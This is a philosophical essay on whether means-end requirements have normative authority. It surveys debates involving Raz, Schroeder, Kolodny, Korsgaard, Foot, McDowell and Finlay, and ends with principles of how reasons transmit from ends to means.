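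Raz prefers an explanation he takes from Michael Bratman, in which the fault lies in how the person's mind is working. The car buyer has an "executive defect" that makes her less effective as an agent, even if it is better that she never gets the car. He adds that this defect can affect adopting aims as well as taking the means to them. Indecision can make someone miss the chance to achieve an aim, but it can also stop her adopting one she could see she ought to adopt. A weak-willed teacher may care about teaching well and still not write the comments on essays that he thinks essential, or he may not care about teaching well although he believes he should. Raz thinks the teacher fails by the same standard in both cases.

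The "myth", then, mixes two things. There are reasons to take means, but they don't depend on anyone's aims. There are also standards for how a mind should work, but they apply to all practical thinking, not just thinking about means.

Raz does give aims a smaller role. Running a marathon on August 20th is crucial for someone who has set out to run one every day that month, while for anybody else it is a chance to find out what a marathon feels like. He thinks the aim activates or strengthens a reason that already existed conditionally, but only if the aim was worth adopting. This seems to cover most of what people mean when they say that a project gives them reasons, though on this account Zach's aim gives him none.

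### Schroeder's reply

Schroeder objects that Raz offers hardly any argument about the principle in dispute, that anyone who has an end has a reason to take any necessary means to it. Schroeder calls this principle Schema Detach. Philosophers who reject it have already denied that ends give rise to reasons, so the talk of a myth adds little. Schroeder also thinks that Raz's own principles make Schema Detach hard to reject. Taking the means to your ends is one way to function properly as an agent. If there is any reason to function properly, then by the facilitative principle you have a reason to take the means, which is what Raz said against Broome.

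Raz answers that a valuable capacity isn't valuable every time someone uses it. It is good to be able to swim, but nobody has a reason to swim whenever she can. Hearing is a closer comparison, because we don't choose to hear, and some sounds aren't worth hearing. Raz thinks rationality is more fundamental than either, because it is part of what makes someone a person. Even so, he sees no value in a murderer being rational about the means to murder. This seems right, and it blocks the argument, because Schroeder needs a reason that is present on every occasion.

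Schroeder also suspects that Schema Detach may be true. Most philosophers reject it because of cases like the man who aims to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn but seems to have no reason to seek security clearance. Schroeder distrusts this kind of intuition because we normally mention reasons only when they are worth thinking about, so a very weak reason sounds like no reason. For example, "You have a reason to eat your car" sounds false. It sounds slightly less absurd once he explains that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and less absurd again when he adds that this is about as poor as reasons get.

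Schroeder suggests that when a reason seems to vanish, it may only have become as weak as a reason can be, and that the reasons we get from immoral aims may be like this. He supports this with an example about evidence. You see Tom Grabit come out of the library and pull a book from under his shirt. If Tom has an identical twin, what you saw is weaker evidence that Tom stole a book. It is still some evidence, since a third identical brother would weaken it further. Raz finds it implausible that nothing ever cancels a reason. When a friend releases you from a promise, for instance, your reason to keep it is gone.

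But Raz relies on weak reasons himself. Broome had attacked the facilitative principle with the case of someone who has a reason not to feel hungry this afternoon. He could avoid hunger by eating the lunch in front of him or by killing himself, but Broome thinks he plainly has no reason to kill himself. Raz replies that he may have one, but that it is too weak to be worth mentioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* points out that a defender of wide scope can say the same about Zach's reason to pay the assassin, in which case the objection to Broome loses most of its force. Some philosophers reject this explanation of the intuitions, but Raz can't consistently use it for hunger and reject it for Zach.

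Even if Schroeder is right about Schema Detach, an aim gives very little authority to the requirement to take the means, because a reason as weak as the reason to eat a car hardly binds anyone. Schroeder himself came to think, in the paper that introduced Zach, that reasons this weak can't explain what goes wrong when someone doesn't take the means.

Raz's reply to his critics also bears on strictness, because he denies that it is always irrational to have an end and intend no means to it. In one example, he wants to give up smoking, has failed with two gradual plans, and now believes that the only way is to stop altogether. He doesn't yet intend to stop because he is still working up the nerve, and he thinks he isn't irrational so far. This is a good objection to Broome's requirement as Broome stated it. It doesn't affect the narrower requirement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's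 *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), which applies only when someone believes she has to intend the means *now*. That requirement can still be strict, but people will breach it much less often.

### Kolodny's challenge

Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, agrees that instrumental rationality is part of functioning well as an agent, but doesn't think this accounts for its full normative significance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry. Standards for good eyesight only let us judge how well someone sees. But when we tell the car buyer she is being incoherent, we seem to be telling her to change something, and she will feel some pressure to do so. Raz thinks this pressure comes from her own belief that the car is worth buying, together with the facilitative principle.

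In 2005 Niko Kolodny proposed a similar explanation for requirements of coherence in general, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's objections as special cases of Kolodny's. Kolodny's challenge is to identify a reason to be coherent. The reason has to be present on each occasion, so it isn't enough that being disposed to coherence is useful. It also has to bear on both beliefs and intentions at once, although reasons for beliefs are normally evidence and reasons for intentions normally concern what is worth doing. Coherence also doesn't reliably bring people closer to what they have reason to do, since they can restore it by a bad change as easily as by a good one.

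Kolodny concludes that rationality only appears to have authority. On his Transparency Account, when we tell the car buyer that rationality requires her to make an offer, we are pointing out what, as she sees it, she already has reason to do. If she is wrong about that, she has no such reason.

Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that the account fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises one difficulty for it with the example of a woman who knows that she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss. Instead she forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is a necessary step. She has gone against her own judgement about what she has reason to do, yet she seems to have put something right.

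Benjamin Kiesewetter and others answer Kolodny's challenge by arguing that an incoherent person always fails to respond to some other reason. In the simplest version, she must have a belief or an end she ought not to have, or lack an intention she ought to have. This version fails when an end is merely permissible, like taking the left of two identical cartons of milk. Nobody ought to take that carton in particular, so it may not be true that she ought to intend the means.

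A better version of the argument considers intending the end and not intending the means together. Suppose the car buyer won't intend to make an offer. Then, on her evidence, she won't get the car, so intending to buy it is pointless, and having the intention also has some disadvantage for her. So whatever she ought to do, it isn't to intend the end without intending the means. But this argument assumes that people ought to know what they don't intend. It also doesn't explain why the woman with the coffee seems to have satisfied some requirement by making the wrong change.

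Other philosophers hold that we have a reason to be coherent as such. Way has pointed to the attention and effort that people waste on an end when they don't intend the means. Bratman argues that we have a reason to govern ourselves, and that each case of incoherence is a failure to do so. He accepts that this reason lapses when someone can't give up her end, even though she is still incoherent, so it would not apply in every case that the strict requirement covers. John Brunero explains what is wrong with incoherence by the failure it guarantees. If the woman doesn't intend to make an offer, and is right that she must, she won't succeed in buying the car. But a guarantee of failure isn't always a reason to change anything, and in Zach's case it is a good thing.

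Kieran Setiya and others have tried to explain the requirement as a requirement on belief. Suppose that intending to buy the car partly consists in believing that you will buy it. The car buyer also believes that she will buy it only if she intends to make an offer. From these beliefs she should conclude that she intends to make one, which is false. One problem is that having a false belief about yourself normally isn't incoherent. Bratman's example of a cyclist raises another. The cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but he doesn't believe that he will, because he knows that he tends to ride on autopilot. He can still be incoherent about the means of getting there.

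Setiya's approach would also require an explanation of why we should obey the requirements on belief. Raz doubts that even a contradiction gives us a reason to revise anything. We all know that some of our beliefs are false, but we can't tell from a contradiction which ones. In the sorites paradox, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them plainly does. Most people who learn of the paradox reasonably go on believing both claims. Schroeder fairly replies that they may still have *some* reason to suspend belief, but such a reason would again be weak.

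Broome came to hold that rationality is probably normative, but neither he nor the replies to Kolodny provide a decisive argument for it. The reasons those replies do support are mostly slight, such as avoiding a little wasted attention. If the ferry operator's forty jobs depend on the discount, the seriousness of her position must come from the jobs, not from the attention she would save by being coherent.

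### Korsgaard on a common source

In "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997), Christine Korsgaard argued that a requirement to take the means can bind someone only if something gives the end authority over them. If they merely desire something, and nothing gives that end authority, they can act on the desire or not without breaking any commitment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how she reaches this view from Kant. On her reading, the *Groundwork* explains instrumental requirements by saying that a perfectly rational being would comply with them, which doesn't tell the rest of us why we should. She prefers an explanation she finds in Kant's later work, that to will an end is to give yourself a law and so to commit yourself to the means. People can still fail to take the means, because willing an end requires only the commitment, not living up to it. On this constructivist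 position, instrumental requirements and the moral law both get their authority from the will.

This account has trouble with weakness of will. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who wills an end must see some good in it and some reason to pursue it. But it seems possible to pursue something while seeing nothing good in it, and a person who does so can still be incoherent about the means. Korsgaard also argues that someone who always lets timidity, idleness or depression derail them never really wills anything and so doesn't exist as an agent. As critics have noted, this gives a reason not to fail constantly, but it doesn't give the car buyer a reason to make an offer this week.

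Camilla Kong objects that tracing hypothetical and categorical imperatives to a common source erases Kant's division between them. The objection seems partly right. If the means bind only when the end has authority, the poisoner's recipe, which Kant accepted as a rule of skill, doesn't bind the poisoner at all. Instrumental requirements would also need as much explanation as moral ones, and Kant thought they needed hardly any. But the two would still differ on Kant's view, because a person can escape an instrumental requirement by giving up the end and can't escape the moral law that way, even if that law comes from her own will.

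Raz notes that he and Korsgaard both think an aim makes a difference only if there was a reason to adopt it. Raz thinks that whether there is such a reason is a fact about what is worthwhile, independent of anyone's will. Korsgaard is not a realist of this kind, but neither would give any authority to Zach's need to pay.

The opposing view is that instrumental reason is self-sufficient. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin 2001) calls its normativity groundless. On a view like this, an end doesn't have to be justified before it can support the means. Many people find that natural, because once they learn that an action would get someone what she wants, they accept that she has a reason to do it without asking for a further premise.

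But the view needs more than a principle about means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if the only truth about practical reasons were that they pass from ends to means, there would be no practical reasons at all, because nothing would supply the first one. Defenders of self-sufficiency usually add that desires supply it, so that people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires. This is a controversial claim about which ends to pursue, since it implies that a madman who wants a nuclear war more than anything else ought to start one.

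### Dreier's regress

James Dreier argued in 1997 that the demand to take the means has a special status. He adapts a puzzle by Lewis Carroll, in which Achilles gives a tortoise two premises from which a conclusion follows. The tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts that too, but still won't draw the conclusion. Adding more premises doesn't help, because the tortoise is unwilling to infer anything from the premises it has.

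Leo intends to renew his passport and knows that he has to send in a photograph, but he doesn't send one. If he also wants to be rational, he has a second aim, and sending the photograph is a means to that too. But Leo already fails to take the means to his aims, so adding a second aim, or a third, doesn't solve the problem. The demand to take the means therefore can't rest on a wish to be rational. If it applies to Leo at all, at least one requirement isn't conditional on his aims.

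This is a claim about the general demand. What Leo must do to meet it still depends on his aims, and he can avoid the photograph by staying at home. The result is close to the single Hypothetical Imperative that Hill found in Kant.

Dreier doesn't take this as support for morality. He argues that we can't give reasons to a person who refuses to take the means to their ends, so accepting the demand to take them is a condition of being open to reasons at all. He concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". This doesn't follow because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, even if everyone who can respond to reasons must be disposed to take the means, that doesn't show what the reasons are. For example, evidence that it is raining may give Leo a reason to believe it even if he is hopeless at drawing inferences.

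The regress doesn't establish authority either. It shows that the demand can't be one more of Leo's aims, but the demand might instead be a capacity he has. He could still ask why he should use that capacity on this occasion, much as someone with good hearing can ask whether a sound is worth listening to.

Jean Hampton argues against people who doubt moral duties on scientific grounds. They find it mysterious that anyone ought to do something regardless of what she wants, since physics has no place for such an "ought", but they see no mystery in the advice to send a photograph if you want a passport. Hampton replies that although what a person ought to do in the passport case depends on her aims, the "ought" itself still needs explaining and is no easier to fit into a scientific picture of the world than the moral "ought".

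If either argument works, someone who accepts instrumental requirements can't dismiss moral duties merely because their authority doesn't come from anyone's aims. This matters because many people find moral duties strange but see nothing puzzling in instrumental requirements. She could, however, reject both. Many interpreters think that Hume did, since he held that only beliefs can be contrary to reason. But that position is hard to accept. Broome describes a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the window is his only way out, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. If these interpreters are right, Hume would have had to say that this man isn't irrational.

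One could also reject the comparison, as Raz and Kolodny do, by denying that any separate instrumental requirement has authority of its own. On Raz's account, this doesn't help the moral sceptic much, because every instrumental reason then depends on something being worth doing for its own sake. But it needn't be a duty, and Raz's examples include canoeing down the Colorado River.

Neither argument shows that there are any moral duties, or what they would be, let alone that nothing could outweigh them. A requirement can be independent of our aims and still have very little weight, as Zach's case shows. The regress doesn't apply to morality either, because it arises only when someone who takes no means to any end can't act on any reason we give him. But Philippa Foot's amoral man, who cares nothing for duty, can still pursue his own aims.

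## Do moral duties bind in a way that requirements resting on aims cannot?

Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) describes an amoral man who agrees that what he is doing is wrong but carries on because he doesn't care. Many philosophers, including some who reject most of Kant's ethics, think that morality still binds him in a way that no requirement resting on his aims could. Foot argued that nobody had shown this.

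### Etiquette and the club secretary

Foot begins by contrasting two uses of "should". Suppose we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we think he is going home. If he turns out to be going somewhere else, we have to take the advice back. But if we tell him that he shouldn't steal another passenger's suitcase, we don't take that back when we learn that he wants the suitcase and doesn't care about its owner.

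Foot's next premise is that etiquette shares this feature, which might seem to be the difference Kant had in mind. The rule that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person applies even to people who think it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member that he shouldn't bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't withdraw the remark on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow.

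The rules of etiquette apply whatever people want, yet nobody regards them as categorical imperatives. We can sensibly ask why anyone should follow them, and someone may be right that he has no reason to. So defenders of the categorical imperative must mean more than that moral rules apply whatever people want. Foot takes them to mean that moral considerations automatically give everyone a reason to act. In an earlier version of the paper, *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971), she argues that these defenders face a dilemma. Either people can create reasons by making up silly rules with a "should" that applies whatever anyone wants, or this kind of "should" doesn't always give people a reason to act, and the defenders have to explain why the moral one does.

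Foot rejects the explanation that the amoral man is irrational. She argues that irrational people in some way defeat their own purposes, and he needn't do that. He is guilty of villainy, but he isn't inconsistent, because he never accepted the rule he breaks and can consistently want other people not to do to him what he proposes to do to them. Foot concludes that moral judgments have no better claim to be categorical imperatives than the rules of etiquette.

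Foot doesn't dispute that morality is hard to escape. A man can avoid being a bad husband by not marrying, or a bad carpenter by not doing carpentry, but he can't avoid being dishonest or rude by saying that honesty or manners don't interest him. Morality and etiquette are therefore alike in whom they apply to and in whether people can opt out of them, and Foot's challenge is about morality's authority.

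Foot finds no ordinary sense of "have to" that explains the "binding force" people often say morality has and etiquette lacks. A man has to go along if strong men are pulling him, someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or suffer for it, and a nurse has to make her rounds as long as she accepts the job. But moral duties aren't supposed to depend on force, penalties or a role that one can resign. Foot suspects that talk of binding force mostly expresses a feeling that strict moral teaching has left in us. We can feel bound without being bound in any special sense, just as we can feel as if we are falling without moving downwards.

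This may well explain the feeling, but it doesn't show that the feeling has no reason behind it. Parents also teach small children strictly not to run into the road, and adults who still feel uneasy about traffic have a good reason to keep out of its way.

Her argument about irrationality has a bigger gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) points out, in 1972 she still held that everyone has a reason to look after their own interests, whether or not they want to. So she accepted one kind of reason that doesn't depend on desire, and she needed to explain why other people's interests couldn't supply another.

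In his reply to Foot's earlier paper (1971), the Kant scholar Lewis White Beck defended Kant by arguing that logic is full of categorical imperatives. If someone accepts the premises of a valid argument, we don't ask what she wants before telling her not to deny the conclusion. This helps Kant less than it seems to, because Foot already had etiquette as an example of an "ought" that ignores people's wishes, and Kolodny's challenge showed how hard it is to find a reason to obey even the requirements of coherence.

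### An army of volunteers

Foot thought that morality could survive even if its requirements were only hypothetical, which many philosophers had denied. In her view, Kant feared that it couldn't because he believed that people who don't act out of respect for the moral law always act for their own pleasure or happiness. But a man may help other people simply because he wants them to do well, and then it is no accident that he does what charity requires. Charitable acts aren't linked to other people's good by chance, the way honest dealing may be linked to success in someone's career.

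Justice is a harder case, because no single end corresponds to it as the good of others does to charity. Foot suggests that a just man might love truth and liberty and want everyone to have a certain minimum of respect. He might refuse to lie even when lying would do no harm, because he wants to live openly with his neighbours. Acting on such aims still takes discipline. Someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher has to get up and work even on days when she doesn't care about being one.

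Foot's example is the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War. The citizens depended on one another's devotion to the city. Any of them might have lost that devotion, but as far as Foot knew, this possibility didn't trouble them, although the Soviet authorities did shoot deserters. Foot thinks moral people should see themselves as volunteers who have joined together to fight injustice and oppression, whereas Kant thought it conceited for people to see themselves as volunteers in the army of duty.

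But volunteers can quit when they stop caring. Foot replied in 1971 that a defender of hypothetical imperatives knows his concern for others might fade, but has given up trying to guard against this by telling himself that he would still be under command. She has a point, since telling a man who no longer cares that he is still under orders doesn't usually make him care again. We can also still call him unjust and stop him from doing harm.

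The objection is about reasons as well as motivation. A member of a volunteer lifeboat crew can resign between rescues without wronging anyone, but if he loses interest halfway through a rescue, the people in the water still have a claim on him. Going out to them triggered a duty that outlasts the devotion that made him volunteer. Foot's 1972 view lets us say that he acts badly if he stops rowing, but not that their drowning gives him a reason to row even if he doesn't care. Most people would find it very hard to deny that he has such a reason.

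Duties that outlast their devotion are also useful to volunteers. Lahno (2006), in *Making Sense of Categorical Imperatives*, uses Hume's theory of promising to explain why. People who don't care much about each other can trade favours over time only if each can count on the other to do his part later. A promise makes this possible, at first because nobody will trust a man again once he has broken his word. People then come to approve of promise-keeping in general, even where it doesn't serve the promisor's interests. The rule now requires him to keep his promise whatever his ends are, and Lahno thinks promising would be useless if it didn't. A rule can therefore exist because of people's aims and still apply to each of them regardless of those aims. Foot could reply that club rules are like this too. Lahno shows why volunteers would want such rules, but not that every member always has a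 reason to follow them.

### Reasons that fall silent

John McDowell replied to Foot in a 1978 paper, "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?". He argued that a moral consideration can motivate someone without a separate desire. Suppose a kind woman at a party sees that another guest is miserable and goes over to talk to him. We can say that she wanted to cheer him up, but we say this because of what she saw and did. Someone without her upbringing might look at the same guest and not see that he needs company.

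McDowell also claimed that a moral requirement "silences" competing reasons rather than outweighing them. Suppose a woman on her way to a concert passes the child in Singer's pond. McDowell would say that her $80 ticket gives her no reason at all to walk on, though it is natural to say that it gives her some reason, which the child's life easily outweighs. On his view, if she sees the situation properly, she won't weigh the concert against the child's life at all, and this would be just as true if the ticket had cost $800.

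Silencing offers another way for a duty to be absolute, because a consideration that gives no reason can't outweigh anything. But not all duties can work this way. The woman who missed lunch to pull a stranger out of a canal still owed her friend an explanation, which suggests that the rescue outweighed her promise without silencing it. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst, 2022) defends McDowell and discusses the particularist spirit of his view. Particularists think that what matters morally varies from case to case and doesn't follow from general principles. Silencing therefore supports absolute verdicts about particular cases more easily than it supports absolute rules such as "never lie".

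Mejia (2015), in *Why Does Kant Think That Moral Requirements Are Categorical Imperatives?*, objects that McDowell's view isn't Kant's. For Kant, virtue is strength in a struggle against inclination, and duties take the form of commands because people have desires that tempt them to act against duty. In one example, Suzy wants a mango but has no money, and realizes she would have to steal one from the market. She can be under a categorical imperative while the mango still tempts her. McDowell could agree, and add that her craving gives her no reason to steal. But he also thinks that a fully virtuous person wouldn't feel torn, which is closer to Aristotle than to Kant.

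Etiquette is a harder case for McDowell. Someone with a very strict upbringing may "just see" that a third-person invitation needs a third-person reply, and this may silence any wish to reply informally. Foot had already objected in 1971 that people who say moral considerations "just do" give reasons can't explain why a devotee of etiquette shouldn't say the same. McDowell needs to explain why the kind woman sees a real reason and the devotee of etiquette doesn't. He also accepts that the amoral man needn't be irrational, since the man may only be failing to see something. So he and Foot agree that the man needn't have reasoned badly, but disagree about whether he has a reason to act morally.

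### Why Foot changed her mind

Foot later tried to supply this kind of explanation herself. In her 1995 article "Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?", quoted in the forum thread *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she writes that she had assumed reasons must rest on a person's desires. She now agreed with her critics, who had accused her of being objective about right and wrong while letting subjectivity back in through her theory of rationality.

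Foot said in a 2002 interview with Alex Voorhoeve, published as *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), that a question from her friend Warren Quinn had changed her mind. Quinn had asked why practical rationality should matter so much if a despicable act could be perfectly rational. Philosophers usually began with a theory of rationality, often based on satisfying desires, and then tried to show that moral conduct was rational by its standards. Quinn's question suggested to her that they had this the wrong way round, and that a theory of rationality should have to pass the test of morality.

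The question isn't decisive by itself. Voorhoeve answered that consistently pursuing what a person cares about is plainly important to her, because the ends are hers. Foot's comparison with prudence is more persuasive. In it, a young smoker says he doesn't care about the chance of getting lung cancer in twenty years. Most of us think he is being silly and that his not caring is part of what is wrong with him. If so, he has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on what he cares about, and it is hard to see why his future health should supply such a reason if justice and charity can't. Philosophy Experiments' *The Natural*, based on another interview, reports the same view, that self-interest is no more of a reason to act than the needs of a child.

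One could reply that the smoker isn't irrational as long as his indifference is consistent. Voorhoeve was drawn to this answer but admitted he was conflicted about it. Foot couldn't have given it even in 1972, because she already thought that self-interest gives people reasons regardless of what they want.

Foot gives her positive account in *Natural Goodness* (2001), starting from plants and animals. Owls need good night vision and deer need to be swift, so an owl that sees badly in the dark is defective, whatever anyone feels about it. Human beings depend on promises, and on not killing one another or taking each other's tools. A person who doesn't see such things as reasons has a defect of the will, much as the owl has a defect of the eyes. People also need to be good at taking the means to their ends, so incoherence between means and ends is a defect of the same general kind. Like Korsgaard,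 Foot traces instrumental and moral requirements to a common source, but she finds it in human life, where Korsgaard finds it in the will.

In "Rationality and Goodness", in the collection *Moral Philosophy*, Foot discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose to be hanged rather than join the SS. If reasons rest on desires, whether he chose rationally depends on what he wanted most, and another boy who wanted to live more than anything would have had most reason to join. On her late view, both boys had a reason to refuse.

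The amoral man may ask why he should care about being a good specimen of his kind. Foot thinks he is asking for a reason where reasons have come to an end. That would be fair if he had agreed that the needs of others are reasons, but he hasn't. She also concedes that "irrational" may not be quite the right word for him. Her change of mind does show that the 1972 argument assumed a theory of reasons that she never defended and that doesn't fit prudence very well. It doesn't show that any duty is absolute, since a species can need its members to keep their promises without needing them to keep every promise at any cost.

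### Ends that nobody can give up

In 1972 Foot set aside the nurse's "have to" because a nurse can always leave her job. But people can't give up all their ends so easily. Kant thought that nobody can stop wanting to be happy, and a requirement that rests on such an end might seem as inescapable as a duty. But in the *Metaphysics of Morals* he argues that nobody has a duty to pursue her own happiness, because a duty constrains people to adopt an end reluctantly and everyone already wants to be happy.

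Other ends are inescapable only for particular people. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams (1985) discusses what he calls practical necessity, in which someone concludes that she must do a certain thing and can't do anything else. The conclusion needn't be moral. A composer might decide that she has to finish her opera, whatever it does to her health. Her conclusion may rest on a desire, but one so central to who she is that giving it up isn't a real option. Williams thought Kant's tradition was wrong to treat this necessity as peculiar to morality.

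Harry Frankfurt gives the example of a mother who concludes it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds she can't. Frankfurt distinguishes her from an addict who hates his craving, because she doesn't want to be able to give the child away.

Ends like the mother's do make instrumental requirements harder to escape. Unlike the geometer, who could drop her project, the mother can't stop caring about her child, and nobody else can release her as a friend can cancel lunch. The requirement to take the means is also strict. If she knows that she needs a job to support the child and doesn't intend to look for one, she is incoherent, and she can't fix this by giving up the end. Happiness gives rise to such strict requirements less often because, as Kant complained, people rarely know which means are necessary for it. But everyone wants to be happy, so requirements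 based on happiness apply more widely. The mother's requirement applies only to people who care about this child as she does.

Even so, being unable to drop an end isn't the same as being bound whether or not one drops it. If illness changed the mother so much that she no longer cared, the requirement resting on her aim would lapse. Her duty to feed the child would remain, as it does for Raz's Annabel, who cares only about her career. Kant could reply that no one ever stops wanting happiness, but that would be a claim about human psychology, and some people with severe depression may be counterexamples.

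An end such as a child's welfare can carry as much weight as any duty in the effort it demands, but the strength of a parent's attachment doesn't determine what it may displace. A mother may give up her life for her child and feel that she had no choice. But suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and has promised it to someone else's child. She may be unable to stop herself from taking it for her own, and most of us would sympathise, but she would still wrong the other child.

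The mother has a reason to look for work because a child is worth caring about, not because she can't stop caring. An addict can't get rid of his craving either, and this gives him no good reason to buy the drug. Frankfurt can point out that the mother endorses her concern and the addict doesn't endorse his craving, but a fanatic endorses his cause too, and that doesn't give it authority. Prudence has authority for a similar reason to the mother's aim, since happiness would be worth having even if people could stop wanting it.

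### Is every "ought" relative to an end?

Some philosophers deny that there is a special moral "ought". In *Oughts and Ends*, Finlay (2009) holds that every "ought" about what to do includes an "in order that", though speakers often leave it out. In his example, Max could evade arrest by mingling with the crowd or by slipping out of the back door. In order that he evades arrest, Max *must* mingle if every possible escape in his circumstances involves mingling. He *ought* to mingle if, given that he escapes, he is more likely to have mingled than to have taken any other option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he is equally likely to try the crowd or the door, and that the crowd works six times in ten and the door three times in ten. He then mingles in two thirds of the cases where he escapes, so he ought to mingle.

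This definition doesn't mention what Max wants. It can be true that he ought to mingle in order that he evades arrest even if he would rather give himself up. An "ought" can therefore be relative to an end without depending on the person's own aims. But Finlay has to explain why we would stop urging Max to mingle once he had decided to surrender, yet might go on telling Grover that he ought to brush his teeth after he says he doesn't care about his health.

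He does so with Paul Grice's theory of conversation. A speaker who leaves out the end talks as if everyone present already shared it. If they obviously don't, listeners will understand her as demanding that they share it. Similarly, a parent who says "we don't belch at the table in this family" to a child who has just belched is telling the child not to do it. "Citizens ought not to condone torture" could mean that, in order that innocent people don't suffer, citizens ought not to condone torture. Leaving out the end adds the demand that we care about those people. "Innocent people ought not to suffer" may be trivially true relative to the end that they don't suffer, in which case its force comes entirely from the demand. Foot similarly thought in 1971 that if people used the moral "should" only of those who share moral ends, they would lose nothing except one way of expressing hostility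 to outsiders.

Evers (2011), in *The Standard-Relational Theory of 'Ought' and the Oughtistic Theory of Reasons*, makes "ought" relative to rules instead of ends. On his theory, you ought to do something if the system of rules relevant in the context requires it, and when rules conflict, the one with higher priority takes precedence. He also wants to explain how it can be true that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews, and had a reason not to, whatever he desired. So he defines a reason as a feature of an act that is needed to explain why a relevant rule requires or forbids it. If "don't kill" is a relevant rule, the fact that an order will kill people is a reason not to give it.

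This makes it rather easy to have a reason. If the rules of etiquette are relevant, the form of an invitation gives everyone a reason to answer in the third person. Foot thought nobody would want to take that side of her dilemma. Evers can say that the reason has little weight, because on his theory weight depends on a rule's place in an order of priorities. An absolute duty could then come from a rule with priority over all others. But further rules set the order of priorities, and the context determines which of those are relevant too.

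An obvious objection to Finlay is that most people don't think they mean anything like this when they say that torture is wrong. He replies that speakers can be mistaken about what they mean. Conflicts between ends are a bigger problem. Finlay considers Cepheus, who in Greek myth has to choose between his kingdom, Joppa, and his daughter, Andromeda. If these are his only two ends, he ought to save Joppa relative to one and Andromeda relative to the other. He may want to know which he ought to choose, full stop, but on Finlay's theory that question has no answer, and Cepheus can only decide. Finlay accepts this, though he doubts that any person could have so few ends.

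If every "ought" is relative to some end, a duty can outweigh an aim only by the standard of a further end. Someone who says that nothing outweighs the duty not to murder may be right relative to moral ends, but a murderer could be equally right that the duty counts for nothing relative to his own. Most people who call the duty absolute mean to deny this. They could be mistaken, but by the same reasoning, Foot's young smoker could say that lung cancer in twenty years doesn't matter relative to his ends.

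## How much of a duty's force passes to the means of fulfilling it?

In Raz's example, Annabel has to feed her two-year-old whether or not she wants to, so she has to buy food. Buying food is only a means, but she can't escape this instrumental requirement by dropping an aim, because feeding the child was never one of her aims.

Philosophers call the passing of force from a duty or a reason to the means of fulfilling it "transmission". If all the force passed, buying food would bind Annabel as strongly as feeding the child does. If none did, she could have a duty to feed the child and still have no reason to go to the shop. Schroeder's explanation of Zach's mistake also relied on transmission, and Brunero (2024), in *The Primacy of the Practical*, derives reasons for intending in a similar way.

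### Six principles of transmission

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six simple principles, which differ in how much force passes to the means and in whether the means is necessary or sufficient for the end. A means here is any action that helps bring about the end. For example, vaccinating children is a means to completing the school year because it prevents illnesses that might interrupt it.

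| What passes | To a necessary means | To a sufficient means |
|---|---|---|
| If you ought to achieve the end, you ought to take the means | Ought Necessity | Ought Sufficiency |
| A reason to achieve the end is an equally strong reason to take the means | Strong Reasons Necessity | Strong Reasons Sufficiency |
| A reason to achieve the end is some reason to take the means | Weak Reasons Necessity | Weak Reasons Sufficiency |

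Raz's facilitative principle doesn't quite fit the table, because it applies only to undefeated reasons and covers any plan that would make the end possible. Raz also made a broader claim, roughly Weak Reasons Sufficiency, that people have reason to do whatever would bring them into conformity with the reasons they already have. His argument against Broome's wide-scope requirement needs this broader claim, as Kiesewetter and Gertken point out in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?* and as Raz himself noted.

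### Means that are costly or wrong

Suppose you ought to take a job in Alaska. Flying would be a sufficient means of getting there, but the ticket costs more than you would earn, and a merchant ship will take you for free. It is false that you ought to fly, so Ought Sufficiency is false. You may still have some reason to fly, which the price outweighs.

The case of the college don is harder because the means is necessary. You have a reason to improve your college's policy, but any change needs unanimous approval and one old don opposes every change, so you could improve the policy only by killing him. Weak Reasons Necessity implies that you have some reason to kill him, and Strong Reasons Necessity implies that this reason is as strong as your reason to improve the policy. Many people would say that you have no such reason.

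Ought Necessity is consistent with this case. Improving the policy requires a killing, which is a strong reason against improving it. So it isn't true that you ought to improve the policy, and the principle doesn't imply that you ought to kill the don. Ought Necessity says that if you ought to achieve an end, you ought to take the necessary means. It therefore also implies that if it's false that you ought to take the means, it's false that you ought to achieve the end.

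This causes trouble for anyone who believes in absolute duties to bring something about. Someone who thought that nothing could outweigh the duty to improve college policy would have to conclude that he ought to kill the don. Nobody thinks that duty is absolute, but an absolute duty to save lives would also require killing someone whenever that was the only way to save someone else. This is another reason to look for absolute duties among prohibitions.

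The losses from several means also have to be added together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a promise requires a person to accept a loss of up to 20, and that keeping it takes three necessary steps that each involve a loss of 8. Any one step is within that limit, but the total is 24. She therefore doesn't have to keep the promise, and it gives her no duty to take even the first step.

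### Means to means

Further problems come from applying the principles more than once. In an example by Ryan Millsap, Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is a means to baking both, and baking a giant loaf is one way of baking a loaf. Applying the principles twice therefore gives Kenny a reason to bake a giant loaf, even though that would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake.

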